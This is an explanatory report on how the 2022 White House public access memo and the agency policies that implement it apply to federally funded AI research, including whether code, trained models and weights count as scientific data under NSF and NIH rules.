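# How the 2022 White House public access memo (the Nelson memo) applies to federally funded AI research

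## What the memo asks for and how it comes to bind a researcher

The Nelson memo, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, is a policy document that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sent to the heads of US agencies on 25 August 2022. In it, Alondra Nelson, then running the office, asked every agency that funds research to make the resulting publications, and the data behind them, free to the public from the day of publication. The policy covers all fields, including machine learning, but does not mention software, source code or trained models. An AI researcher with a federal grant has to work out how a memo to agency heads comes to bind a university laboratory, and which of the laboratory's products it covers.

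### From the 2013 memo to the 2022 memo

OSTP advises the president on science and technology. It is a small office, with a budget of about $8 million a year and 33 full-time staff positions (House Science Committee, 2026). It awards no research grants, so it has to work through agencies that do, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE).

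The first government-wide policy on public access dates from February 2013, when OSTP directed agencies that spent more than $100 million a year on research and development to write public access plans. Public access means that anyone can read research results for free, though it does not by itself give a right to reuse them. The 2013 memo allowed an embargo, a period after publication during which only paying readers can see a paper. The Association of Research Libraries' *2013 & 2022 Public Access Memo Comparison* (2022) describes the 12-month embargo as a guideline for agencies. Publishers could therefore sell subscriptions to new papers for a year before free copies appeared.

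By 2022 every agency covered by the 2013 memo had a policy in place. Nelson credited the 2013 policy with opening more than 8 million publications to the public, with about 3 million readers a day, and named the optional embargo as its main limitation. The 2022 memo removes the embargo and extends the policy to agencies with research budgets under $100 million. Under the new memo, the data underlying a paper should also appear at the same time as the paper. Provisions of the 2013 memo that the new one did not update or supersede remain in place.

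OSTP set one timetable for publications and data and a slower one for metadata and persistent identifiers. Metadata is the descriptive record attached to a paper or dataset, which lists its authors, affiliations, funders and date. Persistent identifiers are permanent codes, such as the DOI on a journal article.

| Step | Publications and data | Metadata and identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Agency sends its plan to OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Within 180 days (February 2023) for agencies spending over $100 million a year on research; within 360 days (August 2023) for the rest | By 31 December 2024 |
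| Agency publishes its final policy | By 31 December 2024 | By 31 December 2026 |
| Policy takes effect | Within a year of publication, and by 31 December 2025 at the latest | Within a year of publication |

### How a recommendation becomes an obligation

The memo's wording is weak, as OSTP only "recommends" that agencies take these steps, "to the extent consistent with applicable law". Ambrose (2022) reported in *US moves to make federally funded research free upon publication* that a journalist asked OSTP whether this wording left agencies free to keep their embargoes. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that the policy "seeks to end the current optional embargo" and that OSTP expected every agency to have an updated policy fully in place by December 2025.

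Many later accounts use stronger words than the memo does. *Federal Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, says the guidance "required" agencies to update their policies. That is a fair description of what most agencies understood, but it overstates the text. The memo's final provisions limit it further. They say it gives nobody a "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law" against the United States, its agencies or its staff, so a reader who finds a federally funded paper behind a paywall cannot use the memo to sue the agency. The memo also does not authorize agencies to undermine rights under the federal copyright and patent statutes.

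The memo itself places no duty on a researcher; that duty arises only after several further steps.

An agency first writes a plan for carrying out the memo, then adopts a policy. OSTP never defined the difference, but an NIH official told GAO, roughly, that the plan describes intentions and the policy puts requirements into effect. DOE, for example, released its plan in June 2023 and its policy in October 2024. Some agencies skip the second document and treat the plan as the policy. The White House left both implementation and compliance to the agencies in an official set of answers about the memo.

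The agency next makes its policy binding by writing it into its award terms, the conditions attached to a grant or cooperative agreement. The legal recipient is normally the university, which accepts the conditions along with the money and must ensure that its staff meet them. If they do not, the agency can withhold payment or end the award under the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide grant rules at 2 CFR 200. (OMB proposed a rewrite of the federal grant rules in May 2026, and NSF has for now dropped its plan to align with it (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).) The researcher learns of the requirement from the university's grants office or the agency's award guide, and may never see the memo itself.

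The date of a grant can therefore matter as much as its subject. SPARC, an open-access advocacy group, lists when each agency's policy took effect and whom it covers. NSF's publication rules apply only to awards made on or after 22 January 2026, while NIH's have covered new and existing awards since July 2025. Two members of the same AI laboratory can be under different rules at the same time if they are paid from different grants.

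The agencies that missed the deadline also show how much force a recommendation has. Of the nine agencies that GAO examined, the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had no updated plan or policy in April 2026. Commission officials said in early 2025 that they did not intend to write one because their existing rules were largely sufficient, but by August they had decided to write one. In May 2026 SPARC counted 20 agencies or agency divisions with updated policies in effect and nine without, including the Department of Defense, which funds a good deal of computing research. GAO counted the department as having acted because it had published a plan in December 2024. Under either count, the award terms determine what a researcher with defense funding must do.

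### The memo since January 2025

Congressional opposition to the memo predates the current administration. In July 2023, House Republicans' draft spending bill for the science agencies included a clause barring the use of federal money to carry out the memo. The law Congress passed in March 2024 did not include the ban.

Later efforts have been instructions in committee reports. For fiscal year 2026, the House committee told OSTP to produce a full analysis of implementation costs if it meant to proceed, and to give 60 days' notice before any action on the memo, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee only encouraged OSTP to clarify the memo, out of concern that agencies might be violating researchers' rights, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

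The memo also disappeared from the White House website. In 2025 a vendor's ORIGINal Thoughts Blog noted that the link to the press release announcing it led to an error page, and took this as one sign that a rollback was possible. This is weak evidence, because the National Archives keeps the websites of past administrations and the memo is still available there. The 2013 memo had also moved to the Obama archive, and Nelson cited the archived copy in 2022 as policy then in force.

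A more substantial change came on 23 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14303, published in the Federal Register (2025) as *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order sets out nine principles for federally funded science, including transparency. It relies on the statute that lets a president regulate the conduct of executive branch employees, so it applies directly to agencies and their staff. Agencies must release the models, with source code where applicable, that they themselves used to produce scientific information with a large effect on public policy. A university group training a model on a grant does not fall under this requirement merely because a federal agency funded the work.

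In June 2025, OSTP issued guidance giving agencies 60 days to write implementation plans for the order. GAO notes that this guidance names open access journals and public data repositories as platforms that enable transparency. According to SPARC, agencies used the plans to show how their existing access policies serve the order's principles, and NSF now presents its access rules this way. Agencies kept the practical content of their policies, and NIH, under the new leadership, moved its start date up from December to July 2025.

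It is uncertain whether the 2022 memo will last. The explanatory statement for Public Law 119-74, the spending act of 23 January 2026, includes a request that OSTP report on the status of its "process of repealing" the memo. The publishers' association STM, in *OSTP to review potential “repeal” of Nelson Memo*, called the request non-binding but said that the administration had concerns about the memo and was reviewing its options. However, the passages reproduced in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) include a line saying that the committees' language indicates congressional intent and "should be complied with". Agencies that depend on those committees for money tend to take such language seriously. The request does not itself repeal the memo, and Katherine Klosek, who handles federal relations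 for the Association of Research Libraries, saw no indication from OSTP at the time that work on a repeal had begun.

By May 2026, OSTP was "apparently in the process of repealing" the memo, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Scholarly Publishing Costs Under Scrutiny by Trump Administration*. OSTP did not answer a request for comment. The House committee's report accompanying the 2027 spending bill treats the repeal as under way. It would have NSF pause any new public access policies until OSTP has finished, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA) in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA thought the bill unlikely to become law.

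No repeal appears to have been completed since, and OSTP does not seem to have replaced or reaffirmed the memo. As of early December 2026, the safest description is that it remains in place while its withdrawal is under consideration.

A repeal would probably change little for a researcher at first. It would remove the memo's recommendation to agencies, but a university would still be bound by its award terms until the agency changed them. McKenzie calls the effect on existing policies unclear, and also finds that the administration seems to support free access to federally funded papers. The administration mainly objects to paying publishers' fees with federal funds.

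### What counts as a publication

The memo applies to "peer-reviewed scholarly publications". Under a footnote, the term always includes research articles in scholarly journals and the final manuscripts of those articles, and it "may" include peer-reviewed book chapters, editorials and conference proceedings. OSTP left that choice to the agencies because it considered them best placed to decide with their own research communities.

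The optional part matters more in AI than in most sciences because it covers much of the literature. Machine-learning researchers publish a large share of their most important work at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers assess full papers and reject most of them. These papers may never appear in a journal. Whether a funder can demand a copy of one depends on whether it has chosen to include conference papers, as the memo says it "may". The memo's definition excludes preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

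The memo calls for papers to be available in repositories that the agency designates, in formats that machines can process and that work with assistive devices such as screen readers. The big machine-learning conferences generally post their proceedings free of charge, although some engineering societies still charge for theirs. Even when a paper is free to read, a PDF on a conference website does not necessarily meet the memo's terms. For a journal article, the author can normally comply by depositing the accepted manuscript, which is the final text after peer review and before the publisher's formatting.

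The definition also affects data sharing. OSTP asks that data underlying a peer-reviewed scholarly publication be free at the time of publication. For all other federally funded data, agencies only have to develop "approaches and timelines" for sharing. If an agency leaves conference papers out of its definition, the data behind those papers fall under this looser requirement too.

The policy still applies to federally funded research when a paper has company co-authors. It covers work "authored or co-authored" by people or institutions where the publication results from federally funded research, and Ambrose reads this to mean that one federally supported co-author is enough. This will come up often in AI, where many papers have authors from both universities and industry.

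### What an AI project produces

An AI project produces more than a paper. Suppose a university group trains a model to find cracks in photographs of bridges. The group needs training data, in this case thousands of photographs with labels marking where the cracks are. It writes code to prepare the photographs and to train, run and test the model. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers come close to the labels. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the code that runs the model can use it without repeating the training. Finally, the group tests the model on photographs not used in training and records how often it is right. The paper reports these test results.

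The memo clearly covers the paper if it appears in a journal. It covers everything else on the list only if it counts as "scientific data", which OSTP defines as recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate research findings. Photographs and test scores fit that definition fairly well, but it is less clear whether code and weights do.

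## Whether code, trained models and weights count as "scientific data"

### The definition in footnote 6

OSTP wrote in footnote 6 of the 2022 memo that scientific data "include the recorded factual material" that is "commonly accepted in the scientific community" as good enough for validating and replicating findings. The footnote excludes drafts of papers, peer reviews, plans for future research, messages to colleagues, preliminary analyses, laboratory notebooks and case report forms from clinical trials. It also excludes physical objects such as specimens and artifacts. Machine-learning researchers often call their code and models "artifacts", but OSTP used the word for physical things, so this exclusion does not cover software.

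OSTP called its definition of "scientific data" "similar to but broader than" the Uniform Guidance's definition of "research data". The eCFR's *§ 200.315 Intangible property* has the current wording of the older definition.

| | Scientific data (2022 memo) | Research data (2 CFR 200.315(e)) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the definition | "include" | "means" |
| Test | Good enough "to validate and replicate" findings | "necessary to validate" findings |
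| Trade secrets and commercial information | Not excluded, but agencies may limit release | Excluded |
| Identifiable medical information | Not excluded, but agencies may limit release | Excluded |
| Laboratory notebooks and case report forms | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| When release is due | When the paper appears | When the agency asks, after a freedom of information request, for data behind findings the government used in an action with the force of law |

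Some of these differences help the argument that code and weights count as scientific data. "Include" can introduce an open list, while "means" normally introduces a complete one. Replicating a finding also takes more than validating it, because the work has to be done again.

### The argument for inclusion

The case for covering code and weights has three steps:

1. The memo's data provision covers whatever other researchers need to validate and replicate a published finding.
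2. Other researchers cannot validate or replicate many AI findings without the code or the weights.
3. The provision therefore covers code and weights.

Fischer (2025) reports in *Journal Responses to New Federal Requirements for Public Access to Scientific Research* that a speaker at the Council of Science Editors' meeting in May 2025 counted the code used to analyze results among the factual materials needed for replication, along with digital stimuli and study protocols. The examples did not include trained models.

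The problem starts with the word "need", which OSTP did not use. Under footnote 6, factual material counts as scientific data if it is good enough to support validation and replication, which is different from requiring researchers to release everything a replicator would need. The idea of need came from paraphrases. Within a week of the memo, Joseph and Steen (2022), in *Updated OSTP Policy Guidance*, told SPARC's members that the memo covered the data "needed to validate" an article's results, and the speaker in 2025 used similar words. The Uniform Guidance does contain a test of necessity, but that test also applies only to "factual material".

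A test of need would also be hard to limit, because it could extend to operating systems, which few people would call scientific data. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian (2025), in *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science*, point out that the same code with the same listed software packages can give different outputs on different versions of an operating system. They sensibly recommend archiving the whole computing environment.

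One argument for counting code and weights as scientific data rests on the memo's purpose. Nelson justified data sharing partly on the grounds that it would make research results more valid, and a dataset may do little for validity without the code that processed it. An agency could reasonably act on this argument when writing its own policy. But anyone using it to interpret footnote 6 would still have to show that code and weights are "factual material".

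Code is difficult to classify as factual material because a training script is a set of instructions, and instructions are neither true nor false. The best argument for including it is that a script also records exactly what the researchers did, often more accurately than the paper does. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that machine-learning papers commonly leave implementation details to the code, and that it is not uncommon for the code to differ from the paper's description. But the traditional record of what a researcher did is the laboratory notebook, which OSTP excluded from its definition of scientific data.

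Weights look more like data because they are recorded numbers. It is a fact that a particular training run produced them, just as a regression produced its coefficients. However, a reader can interpret a handful of coefficients as a finding, whereas people mostly want a billion weights to run the model.

Whether weights count as scientific data depends largely on the paper's finding. If the finding is that one particular model repeats private text from its training data, there is a good case that the model's weights are the factual material behind it. If the finding is that one training method works better than another, the weights are closer to a by-product.

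### What it takes to replicate an AI result

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence on the value of code in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the others. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that had shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that had shared only data. When code was available, poor documentation of it made little difference.

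Those percentages represent six of seven studies and five of fifteen. With samples that small, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. The papers also predate today's large language models. Even so, the result suggests that when a team releases only its data, as a narrow reading of the memo allows, others will often be unable to confirm its findings.

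Researchers can often replicate a machine-learning paper without its original code. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Edward Raff tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%, counting a paper as replicated if at least three quarters of its claims held up, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Software can now do part of this work. Paper2Code, a system that writes code from a paper's text, reached a replication rate of about 45% on a public benchmark in 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since. As code becomes easier to rebuild, the argument that others need the original to check a finding becomes weaker.

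Weights raise a different problem because nobody can rebuild them from a paper's text. Someone with the training data, the code and enough computing power can train the model again, but will normally get slightly different weights. Training starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order, and some of the computer's parallel operations finish in an unpredictable sequence. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a large analysis of language-processing research in which only 14.03% of reproduced scores matched the originals exactly and 59.2% were worse.

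Retraining is therefore enough to test a claim about a method, provided that the claimed improvement is larger than the variation between runs. It may even be the better test, since a result that appears in only one lucky run is weak evidence. Retraining is not enough to test a claim about a particular model, which requires the weights and the code that runs them. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the weights alone reveal little about the data or training procedure that produced them. They consider it most reliable to release all of the training code, running code, data and weights.

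The 2022 memo does not define "replicate." Dasgupta and Nuyujukian use the word to mean repeating a study with newly collected data, in which case the original weights hardly matter. In guidance on President Trump's gold standard science order, OSTP (2025) used it to mean repeating a study under the same methods and conditions, which in AI is very hard to do without the code. The 2025 definition favors counting code and weights as scientific data, but it comes from a different administration and cannot establish what OSTP meant in 2022.

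### What the field accepts

The phrase "commonly accepted in the scientific community" could be read to make the answer depend on what AI researchers usually share, and sharing code has become much more common. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The paper also estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but this is not independent evidence about replication because it was calculated by applying the 86% and 33% rates above to each year's papers.

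Hicsonmez and colleagues found less sharing than Coakley and colleagues did, and a recent decline. In papers from 2021 to 2025 at five conferences, three of which appear in both studies, they found code available for 40% to 50% of papers, depending on the conference. That share fell at all five in 2025, and the share of papers with public weights fell less sharply. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers and relied on what the papers reported, while Hicsonmez and colleagues checked the repositories. For more than a year, some repositories have contained only a promise that the code is coming soon.

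Medicine appears to be further behind in sharing code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack and Giancotti, 2026) found that code sharing is still relatively uncommon in research on models that predict diagnoses and outcomes, and that the shared code is often not reusable. If a field's habits determined what counts as scientific data, the same model could qualify in a machine-learning paper but not in a medical one.

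The wording of footnote 6 suggests, however, that the community has to accept the material as being of sufficient quality, not that it has to share such material routinely. A field can agree that a dataset is good enough to test a finding even if its members rarely post their datasets. This reading is also more sensible, because otherwise a field could avoid the requirement by continuing not to share. Sharing rates matter only as indirect evidence of what researchers think a proper check requires, and in AI that evidence is ambiguous. Most AI researchers seem to regard code as valuable, but the big conferences encourage authors to submit it rather than require it, and they publish many papers without code.

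### The case against inclusion

OSTP's *Frequently Asked Questions 2022 Public Access Policy Guidance* (2022), published four months after the memo, covers articles and data but not code or models. A footnote to the memo lists federal information policies that government researchers must follow, including OMB's open data policies but not its separate 2016 policy on source code.

Near the end of the memo, OSTP assigned an interagency committee to make "publications, data, and other such research outputs" easier to find and reuse. Code and weights clearly fit among the other outputs, but this passage doesn't require their release. The memo's release provision covers "scientific data", a narrower term that OSTP chose even though it had a broader one available.

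The Uniform Guidance supports the same division. One paragraph covers data, and another covers copyrighted works and the government's federal purpose license to them. Copyright protects computer programs as works of authorship but does not protect facts, so code fits better with the works than with "factual material", though weights are harder to classify.

Opponents of including code, models and weights can also cite the memo's protections for owners and for security. Agencies' plans should describe any limits on sharing that arise from law, privacy, ethics, intellectual property or security, and footnote 10 adds national security. Under footnote 11, "appropriate" sharing protects confidential business information, avoids harm to intellectual property, innovation and US competitiveness, and weighs the value of access against its cost and administrative burden. The closing provision that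 protects rights under Title 17 (copyright) and Title 35 (patents) of the US Code also covers Title 18, the criminal code, which includes penalties for stealing trade secrets.

Under these provisions, a university could often justify withholding a commercially valuable or dangerous model, even on the broad reading of "scientific data". But the provisions also apply to ordinary datasets, so they are not grounds for excluding weights from the definition.

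The narrow reading is better for most code and weights, mainly because of the word "factual" and OSTP's silence. The text best supports an exception for weights that are themselves the subject of the published finding. The memo does not stop an agency from going further in its own policy. Agencies did not agree on this point early on. In a preliminary 2023 analysis of nine agencies, cited by Fischer, four had policies specifying which research outputs are needed to validate and replicate findings.

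### An invented example: a model trained on hospital notes

Suppose a university team with a federal grant further trains (fine-tunes) an existing language model on 40,000 hospital discharge notes to predict which patients will return to the hospital within a month. The team publishes its results in a medical journal. The agency's award terms could require more than the memo does.

The memo covers the **paper**, because it is a peer-reviewed article in a journal.

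The notes are recorded facts about patients, and the paper's findings rest on them, so they fit the definition of scientific data. They are not case report forms, since doctors wrote them for treatment, not for a trial. Unlike the Uniform Guidance, the memo does not exclude medical information from its definition. It allows limits on access to protect privacy and to comply with the hospital's data use agreement and an ethics board's conditions. The team would not post the notes online, but it might let approved researchers analyze them on a secure system, one of the options OSTP lists for sensitive data.

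The memo's text does not clearly cover the code. The argument for counting code as scientific data is strongest for the script that calculates the published accuracy figures, because it is similar to the analysis code that the speaker at the editors' meeting had in mind. The argument is weaker for the scripts that clean the notes and train the model.

The **weights** probably don't count as scientific data either, because the paper's main claim is about predicting readmission, not about these particular weights. If an agency did count them, the team would still have grounds to withhold them. A language model can memorize passages from its training data, so a determined user might extract details about patients. The original model's license may also restrict redistribution.

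The **test outputs** are the model's prediction for each patient in the test set and that patient's actual outcome. They count as scientific data because they are recorded facts that directly support the published accuracy figures, and the team can probably release them after removing anything that identifies a patient. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers use such files to recalculate a paper's scores with a short evaluation script. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a simple script took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. The method catches mistakes in calculating and reporting scores, but it would not detect forged predictions.

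### Federal texts that name code, weights or AI datasets

Other federal documents show that the government can name models and weights when it wants to cover them. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) required agencies to share their custom-developed code, "including models and model weights", for AI applications in active use. Agencies also had to publish this code as open source software unless an exception applied, such as a legal restriction or a risk to privacy or security.

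*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 in April 2025. It keeps the wording on models and weights and still requires agencies to share them within the government, but now requires public release only "where practicable", with much the same exceptions.

Both memos bind agencies, not the universities they fund. M-25-21 also excludes the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. The hospital team would have no duty under it. The memos are relevant here because OMB treated weights as a kind of code and covered the data used to develop and test AI in a separate paragraph. Executive Order 14303, the gold standard science order, likewise lists data and models as separate items. All three texts came after the 2022 memo, so they are weak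 evidence of what OSTP intended, but they make it harder to argue that "data" in federal usage ordinarily includes models.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the AGORA database of AI policy documents reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), addresses grant-funded researchers more directly. It recommends a new requirement that federally funded researchers disclose the datasets that AI models use in their work, unless these are proprietary or sensitive. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported this as a proposal, and it binds no researcher unless an agency writes it into its award terms. The passage covers datasets but not code or weights, and "disclose" could mean naming a dataset instead of releasing it. The hospital notes would presumably be exempt as sensitive.

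Elsewhere in the plan, the White House acknowledges that rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to a model's weights and training data, but it says the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer".

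## What NSF, NIH and DOE require of AI projects

NSF, NIH and DOE now have much the same rule for papers. Authors must deposit the accepted manuscript in a repository that the agency designates, so that anyone can read it from the day of publication. According to SPARC's *Guide for Authors Complying with U.S. Federal Agency Public Access*, the agencies do not charge authors to deposit.

The rules on data are less uniform, and the agencies differ most over code. How binding a rule is depends largely on its verb. If an agency says a grantee "must" or is "required" to share something, it can treat failure to share as a breach of the award. If it "expects" sharing, it regards sharing as normal practice, and a grantee who doesn't share should be ready to explain why. If it only "encourages" sharing, the researcher can choose whether to share.

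### NSF: papers and data

NSF responded to the 2022 memo with Public Access Plan 2.0, released on 21 February 2023. According to the University of Utah's *NSF Public Access Overview*, the plan kept NSF's existing repository and called for free access without an embargo, including to juried conference papers (those selected by reviewers). NSF had deferred the next edition of its grant manual, the Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG), so it carried out the plan through short policy notices.

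The most important of these is NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026), dated 22 January. For awards made from that date, the accepted manuscript must be in NSF's Public Access Repository at or before publication. The rule covers journal articles and, as the memo allowed but did not require, juried conference papers and workshop proceedings. NSF-funded researchers must therefore deposit a NeurIPS paper even though the conference posts it free. If they do not, they cannot list it in the project's annual report to NSF.

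In the notice's passage on data management and sharing plans, NSF writes that recipients are "required to share all data supporting NSF funded publications" when the paper appears. Elsewhere in the notice, it writes only that datasets behind a paper "should" be public as the project's plan provides. The two passages are compatible if the plan can allow exceptions, so that the team shares all the data behind the paper unless its plan gives a good reason not to. The University of Utah dates the data requirement slightly earlier, to awards made from 8 December 2025.

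NSF accepts several reasons for an exception, including people's privacy and rights, the validity of results, and the "legitimate interest of investigators". The last is broad enough to cover some commercial plans for a model. Under the previous rules, a recipient could make exceptions itself for a particular field. Now it has to request them in the plan it submits with the proposal, and a later change needs a program officer's written approval if it alters the project's objectives or scope.

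This is awkward for AI projects, which often find training data after work has begun. If the group training a model to find cracks in bridges wants to use photographs from a state highway department, it should settle any confidentiality terms before applying for the grant. Otherwise, it will have promised to share photographs it may not be free to release.

### NSF: code and weights

The January notice also changed NSF's position on software. Under Chapter XI of the 2024 PAPPG, investigators were "expected" to share data, samples, physical collections and other supporting materials with other researchers, but only "encouraged" to share software and inventions. The notice deletes the separate encouragement, adds software and inventions to the list of what investigators are expected to share, and inserts the word "publicly". NSF therefore now expects research groups to publish their code.

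In a smaller edit, NSF changed "sharing expectation" to "sharing requirement" where it describes exceptions. A strict program officer might conclude that releasing code is now compulsory, but this one-word change is weak evidence for that, because the main verb is still "expected" and NSF wrote "required" elsewhere in the same notice for data behind publications.

NSF normally lets universities keep their intellectual property as an incentive to develop it. Under the notice, where such incentives are not "deemed pertinent", the material "should be assigned permissive licenses that allow for public reuse". A permissive license lets others copy, change and build on the code with few conditions. NSF does not specify who decides whether the incentives are pertinent. The university's technology transfer office will probably decide, and it has its own reasons to keep tighter control of a promising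 model.

These NSF provisions do not mention models or weights, but both fit reasonably well under "other supporting materials created or gathered in the course of work", which NSF expects investigators to share. They could also count as software, which the notice treats the same way.

It does make a difference under the award terms. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), in force since 31 July, came six months after the notice but kept the older wording on software:

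| | PAPPG, 2024 edition | Notice, January 2026 | Grant conditions, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Must be free within 12 months of publication | Must be in NSF's repository by publication | Must be free at publication |
| Data behind a paper | Expected, within a reasonable time | Required at publication, unless the plan justifies an exception | Expected, within a reasonable time |
| Software | Encouraged | Expected | Encouraged |
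| Other supporting materials | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The grant conditions prevail over the PAPPG where the two conflict. A university that publishes its code satisfies both, so the difference matters only if a university withholds its code. NSF would have difficulty treating that university as in breach, because the grant conditions only encourage release. Oddly, NSF "expects" the release of model weights if they are supporting materials but only "encourages" it if they are software.

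A university could try the same argument to delay releasing data, but it would be less likely to succeed. The university will normally have told NSF in its plan what it would share and when, and NSF's reviewers assess that plan as part of the proposal.

The grant conditions do not apply to cooperative agreements, which NSF uses for many of its large centers, so an AI institute has to check its own agreement. They do apply to new funding added to existing grants. In February, UW–Madison Libraries' *NSF Public Access Updates Now Available* (2026) advised that awards made before 22 January would likely stay under the previous access rules. But an older grant that has received another installment since 31 July now appears to fall under the rule that papers must be free at publication.

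The conditions also give the government a license, called the federal purpose license, to use copyrighted work produced under the grant, explicitly including software. The government can use the group's code, or permit others to use it, for federal purposes. The license does not require the group to publish the code.

If a recipient breaks the binding rules, NSF can use the remedies in the Uniform Guidance, which the grant conditions incorporate.

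### The coming NSF guidance

NSF intends to replace the PAPPG with the Guidance on Financial Assistance and released a first draft in June 2026. The University of Michigan's *NSF Releases Request for Information* lists changes that include ending the 12-month delay and requiring researchers to deposit both manuscripts and datasets in NSF's own repository by publication. The data requirement would be stricter than the January notice, which encourages researchers to use any online repository that assigns a persistent identifier.

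After receiving more than 3,000 comments, NSF issued a revised version on 28 October and took further comments until 27 November. In its letter on the revision, FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, treats immediate public access as an established NSF requirement. The January wording on software will last only if NSF keeps it in the final Guidance.

Under the revision, NSF would also give written notice of noncompliance and a chance to correct it, whereas the June draft provided for notice only "in most instances". FASEB objects that NSF could still suspend or terminate an award immediately to protect the interest of the government, without defining that interest.

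### NIH: papers, data and models

NIH's access policy applies to articles accepted on or after 1 July 2025. On acceptance, the author submits the manuscript to PubMed Central, NIH's free archive, which releases it on the day of publication. Journals that have agreements with the archive can send the final published article instead. *Research Impacts of New Federal Public Access Policies* (Gee and Shensky, 2025), a training session at the University of Texas at Austin, describes both routes in terms of manuscripts and journals. An AI group with an NIH grant and a conference paper should therefore ask NIH whether the policy applies, because NSF's explicit rule on juried papers does not determine NIH's policy.

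NIH defines scientific data almost exactly as the 2022 memo does, but adds that data count "regardless of whether the data are used to support scholarly publications". Data supporting a paper must be available when the paper is published, and the rest by the end of the grant. If the team predicting hospital readmissions also tests its model at a second hospital, gets poor results and never publishes them, NIH's policy still covers those results.

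NIH's definition of data, like the memo's, covers only "recorded factual material", so most code and weights fit it no better than they fit the memo's. Gee and Shensky found that most funders do not require researchers to publish the software associated with their work, although they saw clear signs that funders and journals were moving toward requiring it. The better reading is that NIH's data definition does not by itself oblige the readmission team to release its training scripts or its model.

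Every NIH applicant submits a data management and sharing plan, and NIH makes the approved plan a condition of the award. If the plan promises to post the code or the trained model, that promise could become enforceable, even though no general rule requires the release. If the team breaks the promise, NIH can add special conditions to the award or terminate it, and may consider the breach in later funding decisions.

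Accepted reasons for withholding data include legal prohibitions, national security, the terms on which an outside party supplied the data, and the terms of patients' consent. Researchers can also withhold data if removing names and other identifiers would not protect participants well enough. The same concerns apply to the weights of a model trained on such data. Before offering to share a model trained on restricted patient or genomic records, a team needs to check whether the restrictions also cover the model.

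### What happened when NIH ended its embargo

*Ending the NIH Embargo Accelerated Public Access to Funded Research* (Wang, 2026) provides good evidence on how well a firm rule works for papers. It compared 1,880 NIH-funded articles published between January and April 2026 with 1,880 from the same months of 2025. The new policy covered nearly all of the 2026 articles and almost none of the 2025 ones. Wang matched each article to another from the same journal and month that PubMed, the government's index of biomedical papers, did not list as supported by the US government, then measured how soon each article became readable in PubMed Central.

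The matched articles help separate the policy's effect from other changes at the same journals. Among journals that were not fully open access, the share of NIH-funded articles in the archive within 120 days of publication rose 31 points, from 24% to 55%, while the share of matched articles rose 3 points, from 16% to 19%. The 28-point difference is the estimated effect of the policy. Across all 327 journals, the estimate was 19.4 points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 25.2).

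The policy aims for access on the day of publication, but only 0.1% of the 2026 NIH-funded articles were in the archive by that day. The estimated effect on the share archived within a week was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four months, about a third of the articles were still missing.

Most of the delay came before anyone submitted the manuscript. NIH asks for it at acceptance, but the median manuscript arrived 72 days after acceptance, while the median article was published 9 days after acceptance. NIH's system has no record of an article until an author or publisher submits the manuscript, and NIH checks compliance later, when it receives progress reports.

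The four-month result is fairly convincing because the same comparison between 2024 and 2025, before the policy changed, showed a difference of only 1.4 points. The result for the first days is less certain because it depends on which date is used. Wang used the date when an article actually went live. The estimated effect by publication day was 5 points when using the archive's official release date instead. PubMed had also not finished labeling NIH-funded papers from 2026, so the sample may not represent all of them. An article missing from the archive may still be free on the journal's website.

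Wang also reports that the median wait for author manuscripts fell from 374 days to 70. This drop overstates the improvement because the figure counts only manuscripts that had already appeared, and those from 2026 had less time to appear.

Compliance with even a clear requirement grows slowly when it depends on busy authors remembering to upload a file. For AI projects, sharing data and code probably depends on authors even more, because publishers are less likely to deposit these than papers.

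### NIH's preprint plan

NIH may soon ask for papers earlier. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it would issue a draft policy under which all researchers it supports would share results through eligible preprint servers (NIH, 2026). Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that many manuscripts are published late or never, so the public waits months or years for findings it has paid for.

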